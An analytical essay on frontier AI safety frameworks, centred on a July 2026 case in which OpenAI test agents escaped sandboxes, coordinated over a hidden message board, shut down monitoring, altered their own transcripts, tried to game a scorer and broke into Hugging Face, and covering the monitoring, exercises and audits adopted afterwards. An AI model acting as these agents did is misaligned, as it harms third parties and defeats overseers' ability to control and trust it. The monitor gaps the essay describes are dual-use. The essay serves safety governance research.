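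Both rules focus mainly on harm that has already happened. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Larch's developer would probably not have to report the jailbreak under either rule if nobody had yet used it to hurt anyone. Authorities would then lose the chance to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

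Voluntary commitments partly fill this gap. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the US government, but it set no deadline. OpenAI commits to meeting its legal deadlines and to considering whether to tell anyone else. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments if a model at a critical capability level posed a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

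### Correcting the risk assessment

If Larch's developer had assumed that the three layers rarely failed together, a prompt that defeats all of them is evidence that the assumption was wrong. Blocking that one prompt doesn't restore the original case for releasing Larch. The developer needs to estimate the risk again and ask which other prompts might work for the same reason.

After investigating an incident, OpenAI may hold a review "if needed" to record what it learned. A serious incident can also trigger OpenAI's EU clause on updating safety reports. The clause sets no deadline for the update.

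Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering how its safeguards have changed and where its practice differed from what it had described. It promises analyses between reports only when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks, so a failed safeguard on an existing model does not trigger one. If Anthropic discovered such a failure just after publishing a report, its policy would allow it to wait up to six months before publishing a corrected assessment, although it could act privately much sooner.

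O'Brien and colleagues recommend an extremely high bar for redeploying any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, with tests that ideally involve outside auditors. A framework could set that bar in advance, because a company losing money every day while the model is offline has a strong incentive to accept the first repair that seems to work.

### Once the weights are public

Every restriction described so far requires the developer to control access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make people use it or delete the old one. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copies, and they don't have to report how they use them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposal because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

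Theft of the weights has the same effect, as would a model copying itself to computers outside the company. Business partners holding the weights is a smaller problem of the same kind, which the developer can address with a contract that requires them to carry out any restriction it orders.

Public weights can also weaken other companies' safeguards. In one scenario, someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and attackers use it to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger, closed model. The closed model's developer can't repair the filters fast enough and has to withdraw the model.

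Companies that rent out computing power still have some control, because large deployments usually run in their data centres. These companies could help identify who is running a dangerous model and shut it down. They can do much less about someone who runs a small model privately, and for some dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, one private user may be enough to cause the harm.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have to use the release decision to limit risks that, with a closed model, they could limit later through detection, restriction and withdrawal. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company does not release a model it rates as high risk unless it can reduce the risk to a moderate level. For an open-weight model, that rating should assume that users will remove the safeguards, so the developer would need to test a version without them, after skilled staff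 have fine-tuned it for the dangerous task.

A developer could also offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights only after some months without a serious failure. This would expose jailbreaks and unexpected uses while the developer could still respond to them. The safety margin for an open model would still have to cover improvements for as long as people may keep using it.

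## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a test of OpenAI's framework

The weights of the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in never left OpenAI, so the company could have stopped the model at any time. But OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July 2026, six days after the attack ended. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had been in force for 15 months by then, so its rules can be tested against a real failure.

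### The sequence of events

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI identifies the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and Internal Model 1 (IM1). IM1 was a research model, similar in scale to Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. An agent is a running copy of a model with tools and a task of its own. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

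| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
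| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
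| 20 July | OpenAI found credentials that linked its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research published reports | |

During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

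*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

The three investigators, from METR and Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted free use of its models but no payment. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators did not examine OpenAI's response or planned fixes. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing story, but it could have left things out. Reuters had already reported other warning signs, including models that shut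 down monitoring systems during earlier tests, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

### Which safeguards failed

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would have interfered with a test of hacking ability. The agents also worked without the instructions and automatic reviews that constrain those products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the standard ChatGPT set-up can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI designed the test behind this figure after the incident, but the result suggests that the missing safeguards mattered.

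Agents twice got round the internet restrictions meant to isolate them, first in May and again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, the day after cybersecurity tests resumed. Repairs in between had blocked the weaknesses staff knew about, but the agents soon found others.

Nobody had turned on monitoring of the agents' reasoning for these tests, although OpenAI already used it for many frontier training runs and most internal coding work. According to Constantin, Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated the model. The need to measure the models' full ability does not explain why monitoring was off, because monitoring alone does not stop a model from attempting a task.

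Ordinary security monitoring worked before the attack, but the people who received the alerts did not stop the agents for good. In June, responders discovered that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the board or understand its significance. They therefore treated the problem as a compromised service, not as a group of agents working together.

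### What the framework required

GPT-5.6 Sol had a High rating for cybersecurity, but OpenAI's technical report gives no rating for IM1. OpenAI's April 2025 framework mainly covers models that the company plans to deploy. Two clauses could still have covered IM1. One applies to agents deployed only inside the company if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". The other calls for OpenAI to assess a version during development if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but OpenAI does not say in the report whether the group considered IM1.

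IM1 may even have been close to the Critical threshold. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The July agents attacked a hardened system using previously unknown flaws, and no human directed them to. But hundreds of agents worked together and used passwords that people had accidentally made public, so the attack does not prove that one copy of IM1 could have done the same.

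The table shows which duties applied to models still in training or testing.

| Duty in the April 2025 framework | Did it apply before release? | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security, with staff monitoring logs around the clock | Yes, for High models | Alerts reached staff, but isolation failed |
| Safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour | Only for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Few employees used IM1, so the duty probably did not apply |
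| Monitoring of a model's actions and reasoning | Not specifically, since the framework gives it only as an example of a safeguard | It was off |
| Safeguards throughout development | Only for Critical models | OpenAI had not rated any model Critical |
| Review of safeguards that do not work as expected | Unclear | OpenAI made repairs on 5 and 6 July, then resumed testing |

Under the framework, testers should use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. But this removes a safeguard while testers are asking the model to attack something, and the framework does not require extra isolation or monitoring to make up for it.

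Once OpenAI knew of the breach, the framework required little. If there is "reasonable evidence" that safeguards are not working, the company must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group can also fast-track an urgent report. Neither provision sets a deadline, and neither requires OpenAI to stop a test or tell a victim. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover IM1 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

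OpenAI did much more than its framework required. It temporarily cut off outside network access for its research sandboxes, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of IM1 and models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

The duty to review safeguards may also have applied well before the breach, because unauthorised internet access in late May was good evidence that the isolation was not working. If the framework had required a review within a week, OpenAI would have had to finish the review more than a month before the attack.

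### The three kinds of error

The break-in involved all three kinds of error to some degree. OpenAI understated what its model could do, and Pachocki links this directly to the lack of monitoring. A higher score on ExploitGym might not have corrected the mistake, because the test gives each agent its own task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A framework that rates one model at a time can therefore underestimate what hundreds of copies could do if they found a way to communicate.

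Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. He thinks developers should reassess a long-running task whenever the model gains a new ability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Under that rule, OpenAI would have reassessed the July agents when they first reached the internet, provided someone was monitoring them.

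The case for calling this an unlisted risk is weaker. OpenAI already tracked cyberattack as a risk, and its framework warned that a High model able to act autonomously for long periods might get past sandboxing and monitoring. But the framework did not anticipate cooperation between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, and the only collusion it mentions is between a model and the models that oversee it.

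The most direct explanation for the break-in is that the isolation and the process for acting on warnings both failed. Underestimating the model probably made both failures more dangerous, because it left fewer other safeguards in place and made it easier for staff to let a test continue. But OpenAI didn't need to know IM1's full ability to see that an agent was using the internet without permission.

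### More monitoring and a pause in training

On 18 August, OpenAI described its new monitoring system, which runs detectors that need little compute on the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects it, even if OpenAI meets both targets.

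The system uses about 20% more computation, though the amount varies between tasks. The two-week training pause that summer covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment.

By late October, the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. For other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covered most but not all work. The August rule, which applied to training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, had no such exception. If "most" reflects a real gap in coverage, another model like IM1 could go unmonitored.

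OpenAI does not yet know how well its first layer of detectors recognises unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore sends a random 5% of the activity that these detectors do not flag to the next layer, according to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article in Diario TI. This may reveal what the detectors miss, but a single brief incident that they miss would have only about a 5% chance of being sampled.

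### The October replay

On 29 October, OpenAI published the results of a test in which it ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to stop the agents before they could access outside services.

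It is unclear which escape OpenAI means. In the technical report's timeline, agents regained internet access just over three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after they regained access would have given about 76 hours' warning. OpenAI may instead be counting from the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and then reached the internet. By that morning, other agents had already broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. If OpenAI is counting from that night, the alert could have protected Hugging Face but would have come too late for Modal's customer.

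Passing the replay is weak evidence that OpenAI's monitors would catch the next incident, because engineers already knew what had happened in this one. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had used hindsight to make the monitors better at recognising the behaviour seen in July. A monitor that misses half of all new kinds of incident could still be almost certain to catch one its designers had studied for weeks.

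The agents in a recording also cannot react to being watched. The agents in the July incident looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. But the July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which made them easier to catch than a model that hid its intentions.

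An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff received a real warning, correctly traced it to ExploitGym, and let the test continue. The replay could not show whether they would have stopped the test under the new rules, or whether many false alarms would have distracted them. *Diario TI* notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation. A more convincing test would use incidents unknown to the engineers who tuned the monitors.

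### A second test in September

The DNS incident of 20 September was such a test for OpenAI, and staff also had to respond while the agent was still running.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to an alert | About 11.5 days | Within 15 minutes |
| From the alert to stopping the work | About 5.5 hours until staff began to stop the tests | About 2.5 hours |
| Pause in training afterwards | Two weeks | 11 days |

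The July figure in the table starts from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. The comparison is imperfect because the September agent only sent questions to an outside chatbot, while the July agents attacked several systems. Still, detection was far faster in September. That is better evidence for the new monitors than the replay is, although one success doesn't show how often they would miss an incident. OpenAI is also more likely to learn of incidents its monitors catch than of those they miss.

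The other safeguards performed less well. Network isolation failed again, a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls, and staff were slow to stop the work. In July, agents gained high-level access to several clusters only about 13 hours after first running code on a Hugging Face server. A delay of two and a half hours could therefore matter a great deal in a more serious attack.

OpenAI's framework came closer to requiring the September halt than the summer pause, because OpenAI had rated Astra Critical by the time of the halt. That rating meant OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards during development, and an agent had just reached the internet, which was evidence that the safeguards were not yet sufficient.

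### Whether the framework failed

There is a good case that OpenAI's framework failed this test. OpenAI had listed cyberattack as a risk, recognised that a model might get past a sandbox, and allowed itself to assess models during development. It also had warnings in May, June and early July. The framework still did not lead anyone to turn on monitoring or keep the tests stopped.

The opposing view is that OpenAI never wrote the framework for this stage of development and closed the gap once it became clear. Most of the framework's safeguards apply from deployment, and before July OpenAI considered its frontier training runs and internal deployments riskier than tests like ExploitGym. The damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied some private data and code, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

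This is a fair reading of the framework's text, but it does not excuse the gap. The framework required little protection during testing, on the assumption that a sandbox would contain the model. A robust framework would have limited the harm when that assumption proved wrong. The gap also does not explain why staff who knew of the failures allowed testing to continue.

It is also unclear how fully OpenAI has corrected the problem. The September incident suggests that it can now detect an escape quickly but not yet prevent one reliably. The new monitoring rules also began as operating decisions while OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, and the company could relax them more easily than a published commitment.

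The next failure may also do more harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, gives her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

Outsiders could better judge the framework's role if they knew whether the Safety Advisory Group had discussed IM1 before July, and why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI did not ask the independent investigators to examine its response, but California's suit against the company may make some relevant records public.

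## Testing the framework itself with exercises and adversarial review

OpenAI had tested its models and many of its safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in. Those tests could not have shown that on-call staff would trace a real warning to its source and then let the work continue. A developer can find that kind of weakness only by testing its framework, meaning the written rules together with the people who apply them.

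Larch's developer tests the model by measuring how well it answers biology questions, and tests a safeguard by counting how many dangerous requests the classifier blocks. It tests the framework by assuming that one of those results is wrong and checking whether the rules still lead someone to limit the harm in time. A company with accurate tests and a good classifier could fail this check because nobody has authority to restrict a model at the weekend. OpenAI's replay of the July attack, described in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, tested a safeguard rather than the framework.

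### Four methods

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. Larch's developer would gather about eight people who wrote or use the framework, including some from sales and security, and ask them to imagine that, a year from now, Larch has contributed to a catastrophe even though the company followed every rule. Each person would write down possible causes alone, so that the most senior person's opinion didn't influence the others. The group would then combine the lists, pick the most serious causes, and look for the clause that should have prevented each one. The result would be a ranked list of failures, with a name next to each missing or weak clause.

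Part of the benefit is social, because people are explicitly asked to criticise the plan. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington also found in a 1989 experiment that people gave more explanations for an outcome when they treated it as certain, though more explanations aren't necessarily better ones. Colleagues who share an assumption will rarely think to suggest that it was false.

A worst-case scenario list is more systematic. Alaga and colleagues compare it to deterministic risk assessment in the nuclear industry, where engineers assume that a particular accident happens, however unlikely, and calculate whether the plant stays safe. A standard case is a break in the largest cooling pipe while one safety component is out of order. Larch's developer could draw up 20 such cases from its threat models and other companies' incidents, adding an extra failure to each. For each case, staff would write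 down which clause applies, who acts, how quickly, and how much harm remains. Empty cells in the resulting table would show gaps in the framework, and staff could redo the table whenever the framework's text changes.

The weakness of exercises is that they test only the cases someone chose. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, safety analysts had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. The operators then misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

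Tabletop exercises test how people apply a safety framework as well as what it says. A facilitator reads out a scripted emergency one event at a time, and the people who would handle a real one explain what they would do. Observers record each decision, how long it took, and any disagreement about who could make it, so the developer can see where the process stalled. An exercise is easier than a real emergency because describing a response is quicker than carrying it out, nobody loses any money, and everyone is available if the exercise is announced weeks ahead.

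In an adversarial review, outsiders try to break the framework. A good goal is to find a sequence of events in which the developer follows every clause and a catastrophe still happens. Reviewers need the text, records of past decisions and interviews with the staff who made them. They write up each weakness, and the developer must respond to each one. Reviewers who have only the public text, such as Collman and colleagues, can criticize its reasoning but can't check how staff interpret a clause under pressure. Inside access helps with this, but reviewers can still miss whatever the developer doesn't show them, and they may soften their criticism if they hope to be invited back.

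### A tabletop exercise for Larch

Suppose Larch has been on sale for three months. Its developer cleared it as below High in biology because it scored 55% against a threshold of 70%. The chief executive, two members of the safety advisory group, the on-call engineer, the heads of security and sales, and a lawyer meet with a facilitator and two observers. They may use only powers they hold that day, and they must cite the clause that grants each one.

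| Scripted time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A user publishes a set-up with which Larch scores 80% on the biology test |
| Monday, 15:00 | Staff repeat the test once and get 78% |
| Monday, 16:00 | The safety lead, who chairs the advisory group, is hiking and out of reach until Friday |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | A rival launches a stronger model, and large customers start comparing the two |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | A journalist asks whether Larch is still safe to use |
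| Thursday, 11:00 | The rival's model scores 85% with the same set-up and has no comparable safeguards |

The framework has to answer at least seven questions.

| Question | An adequate answer | What a gap looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does an outside score reopen the classification? | Yes, if staff can reproduce it | The clearance stands until the next scheduled test |
| What happens to Larch in the meantime? | Detailed biology answers go off by default | Larch stays fully available because nobody has decided anything |
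| Who replaces the safety lead? | A named deputy with the same powers, and a second deputy | The advisory group doesn't know whether it can meet |
| How much evidence is enough? | Staff cannot rule out that Larch is High | Someone asks for a laboratory trial that would take months |
| Can the rival's launch affect the decision? | Not the temporary restriction, and any later change needs written reasons | Lost sales influence the decision, but nobody records how |
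| Who has to be told, and when? | A list of authorities and customers, with deadlines | The lawyer can't tell which of the company's documents applies |
| What ends the restriction? | A retest with a stated pass mark | Customers complain until the company lifts it |

The exercise might go as follows. On Monday afternoon, the engineer explains that she could switch off detailed biology answers in minutes, but finds no clause that lets her do so without approval. The two advisers agree that Larch may be High but disagree about whether they can make a recommendation without their chair. The chief executive can act alone but wants their advice first. On Tuesday he hears about the rival and asks for another test. He approves the restriction at 18:00 on Wednesday, 57 hours after the user's post, even though none of the participants wanted to keep selling a dangerous model.

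The same script would probably expose gaps in a real framework. Under OpenAI's (2023) framework, the Preparedness team can request an urgent review and leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so a missing chair could not block a decision forever. But the chair makes the group's final decisions, and the governance section doesn't name a deputy or specify what happens to a released model while leadership decides.

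The rival's launch would test a clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. On the Thursday of the exercise, someone would have to decide whether a single score of 85% is enough to confirm this change.

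OpenAI has since adopted better defaults for research, including the 30-minute limit on ruling out a false alarm, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines go further for training runs, which should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. An automatic pause works even if the safety lead can't be reached. Larch's developer could adopt a similar rule for released models that turns off detailed biology answers if nobody has refuted a reproduced score within 12 hours.

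After changing the framework's text, the developer should repeat the exercise with a different script, different people and no warning. Reusing the script would mostly test the participants' memory.

### Drills and reviews of risk reports

OpenAI's 2023 framework promised a similar exercise. The Safety Advisory Group was to call for safety drills, with at least one a year recommended, so that staff could build "muscle memory" and work out default responses to emergencies. The drills were also meant to show how decisions would hold up against commercial pressure and the company's culture. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed them for that reason. They would have tested the framework itself, but OpenAI did not promise to publish the results, so outsiders could not tell whether any drill took place or what it changed.

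The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the commitment to drills. It provides for third-party "stress testing" only of safeguards, and only when OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. OpenAI listed incident response, outside expert input and framework updates among the contents of its Frontier Governance Framework when it announced it in May 2026, but did not list drills.

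In its framework, the chipmaker NVIDIA commits to regular drills. A drill tests the framework only if staff have to make a decision under its rules, such as whether to cut off access to a model's weights. If they only practise cutting off access, they are testing a safeguard. Alaga and colleagues list drills under compliance instead of robustness, because a drill also shows whether staff follow existing rules.

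In October 2025, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. The policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 provides for outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment exercises that METR ran that year, alongside its reviews of developers' assessments.

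These reviews come closer to testing the framework than an ordinary model test does, because the reviewer challenges the reasoning behind the company's decisions. For instance, a reviewer could find that Anthropic had underestimated a danger. But METR reviewed one conclusion about one set of models, and did not test what Anthropic's staff would do if that conclusion turned out to be wrong a month later.

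### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies safety cases to decisions about deploying AI. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe, and the paper traces them to safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for applying safety cases to training. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

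Some of the guidelines would make a framework harder to ignore. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case for a training run, and any of them could veto it. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would store tamper-proof records of agents' actions and use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes.

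Most of this work tests models and safeguards rather than the framework itself. The main exception is the "Dissents (pre-mortems)" item that Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If staff have to argue in writing that a run will go wrong, one of them may notice that the rules would allow the failure. But the exercise would still concern a single training run, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so staff would not have to imagine a failure like Larch's, three months after release.

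Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would give exercise designers far more material. For example, they could take an attempt that a sandbox blocked and write a scenario in which the sandbox fails.

### The four outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably. ITPro described the four organizations' tasks. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

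| Assessor | Extent of the work | Publication | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Two reports | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment still under discussion | Public terms less detailed than Apollo's | Narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed |
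| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training runs | Lessons and findings as the work continues | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements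 over time.

Access to what staff say and write matters more for testing a framework than for testing a model. Apollo can measure whether a model hides its reasoning if it has a copy of the model and enough computing power. But it would need to talk to staff or read what they wrote that day to find out why they let a test continue after an alert. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

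Apollo's terms with OpenAI are still better than those for some earlier work. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions.

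Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They also don't test whether those commitments would work, because each assessment examines either models and safeguards or the tests of them. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to testing the framework. For that assessment, OpenAI intends to share how test results affect its release decisions. If Transluce can compare several results with the decisions that followed, it may find that bad results don't reliably delay releases.

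OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents third-party tests as evidence about capabilities and safeguards. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI commits to evaluating "both models and safeguards" at each stage, with a safety review before a model moves to the next one. Such a review applies the framework's rules to a model without testing the rules themselves.

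### What banks and nuclear plants found

Banks and nuclear plants have been through much larger exercises. In a bank stress test, regulators write a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital to absorb its losses. In 2009, US regulators tested 19 large banks, found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total, and published the results for each bank. The government was ready to supply any capital that the banks could not raise from investors.

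The scenario was not especially harsh. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, and the real figure was 9.3%. The test helped restore confidence anyway, probably because it produced specific failures and there was money to correct them.

Only seven of the 91 banks in Europe's July 2010 stress test failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later, the cost of supporting its banks pushed Ireland into an €85 billion rescue package. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next round comfortably in July 2011 and needed rescuing that October.

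The 2010 European bank stress test counted losses on government bonds only if banks held them for trading, although banks planned to keep most of their bonds until maturity. European governments were insisting at the time that none of them would default, so testing for a default would have been awkward for the authorities. An AI developer that writes its own exercise has a similar reason to leave out the emergency it is least able to handle, such as the chief executive overruling the safety team to match a rival's launch.

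A demanding test can also become outdated. Frame, Gerardi and Willen studied the US government's stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator built its model on data from before 1998 and never re-estimated it as the mortgage market changed. Both companies met its capital requirements until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. If an AI developer uses the same drill every year, its staff will get better at that drill while its models acquire abilities the drill doesn't test.

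European regulators designed a more revealing test for nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Plant operators had to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and work out when the situation would suddenly become much worse. National regulators checked the answers, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work.

The European Commission published the results in October 2012. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. At 81 reactors, the emergency equipment was not stored where it would survive a severe accident. The Commission estimated that improvements across Europe would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion, and each country had to produce an action plan that others then reviewed. The main tests did not cover sabotage or the evacuation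 of nearby towns.

AI developers could copy the central idea by making a scenario worse until their framework fails, rather than testing whether it passes one chosen scenario. Larch's developer might find that it can restrict the model within six hours if the safety lead is away, within a day if her deputy is away too, and not at all if the alert arrives during a company holiday. No AI developer has a measure as precise as a bank's capital ratio, but developers can easily measure how many hours a response takes and compare that with the time an attacker would need.

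### What a developer could publish

The faults a test finds may still go unfixed. In October 2016, the British government ran a three-day exercise called Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise's report concluded that the country's plans could not cope and made 22 recommendations. Fewer than half were complete by June 2020, several months into a real pandemic. The government had still not officially published the report, so Members of Parliament and journalists did not know about the recommendations and could not press ministers to complete them.

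A developer could publish a short record of each exercise that lets a reader check what happened. It would include:

- the date, and the version of the framework that was in force
- who wrote the script, and whether participants had seen it
- which decision-makers took part, by role
- how long each major decision took
- every gap, with the old wording of the clause next to the new one
- who has to fix anything still open, and by when
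- the result of the repeat exercise

For Larch, the entry might report that restricting the model took 57 hours because nobody could replace the safety lead. It might add that the framework now names two deputies and that an unannounced repeat in June took seven hours. The developer could leave out details that would help an attacker, such as how to disable a particular monitor. An outside observer who attended both exercises could confirm that the omissions did not hide a worse result.

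The old and new wording matters most because it is the hardest part to fake and the easiest to check, since any resulting revision should appear in the published framework. A record that lists no gaps would be less reassuring than one that lists several, because after the European bank tests a reader would have good reason to suspect that the script was too easy.

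## Scheduled revision as a way to adapt or to weaken commitments

A developer has to change its framework when an exercise reveals a gap. It may also need to do so because a threat model was wrong, a test has stopped working, or models have gained unexpected abilities. Alaga and colleagues therefore count regular revision towards a framework's robustness. OpenAI described its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as a "living document".

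But a developer that can correct a rule can also drop it. Suppose Larch's developer promises in January to halt training if Larch reaches High before the safeguards are ready. The promise costs nothing at that point, because Larch is far below the threshold. In June, Larch reaches it, and a halt would cost $40 million. Breaking the promise would cost $100 million in fines and lost trust, but rewriting it would cost only $5 million in bad publicity. A developer that cares only about money will rewrite it. Such a developer keeps its promise only if:

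cost of keeping it < cost of breaking it, and cost of keeping it < cost of revising it

Tougher penalties for breaking a framework therefore do not make a commitment more binding if it is easy to revise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977 as time inconsistency, where the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes. This does not require cynicism, since staff under pressure to release a model may sincerely come to believe, sometimes correctly, that the rule blocking the release was a mistake.

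### Four kinds of revision clause

| Clause | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Microsoft reviews its framework every six months | A lot can change between reviews, and a review may change nothing |
| Triggering event | OpenAI reviews its tracked categories when it learns "significant new information" | The developer decides what is significant |
| Before the next threshold | OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical | A model may reach the threshold sooner than expected |
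| Rival's conduct | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | One careless developer can lower the standard for others |

If capabilities double every four months, as in the earlier example of a safety margin, they grow eightfold between annual reviews. A fixed interval therefore mainly ensures that someone rereads the rules even if nothing alarming has happened.

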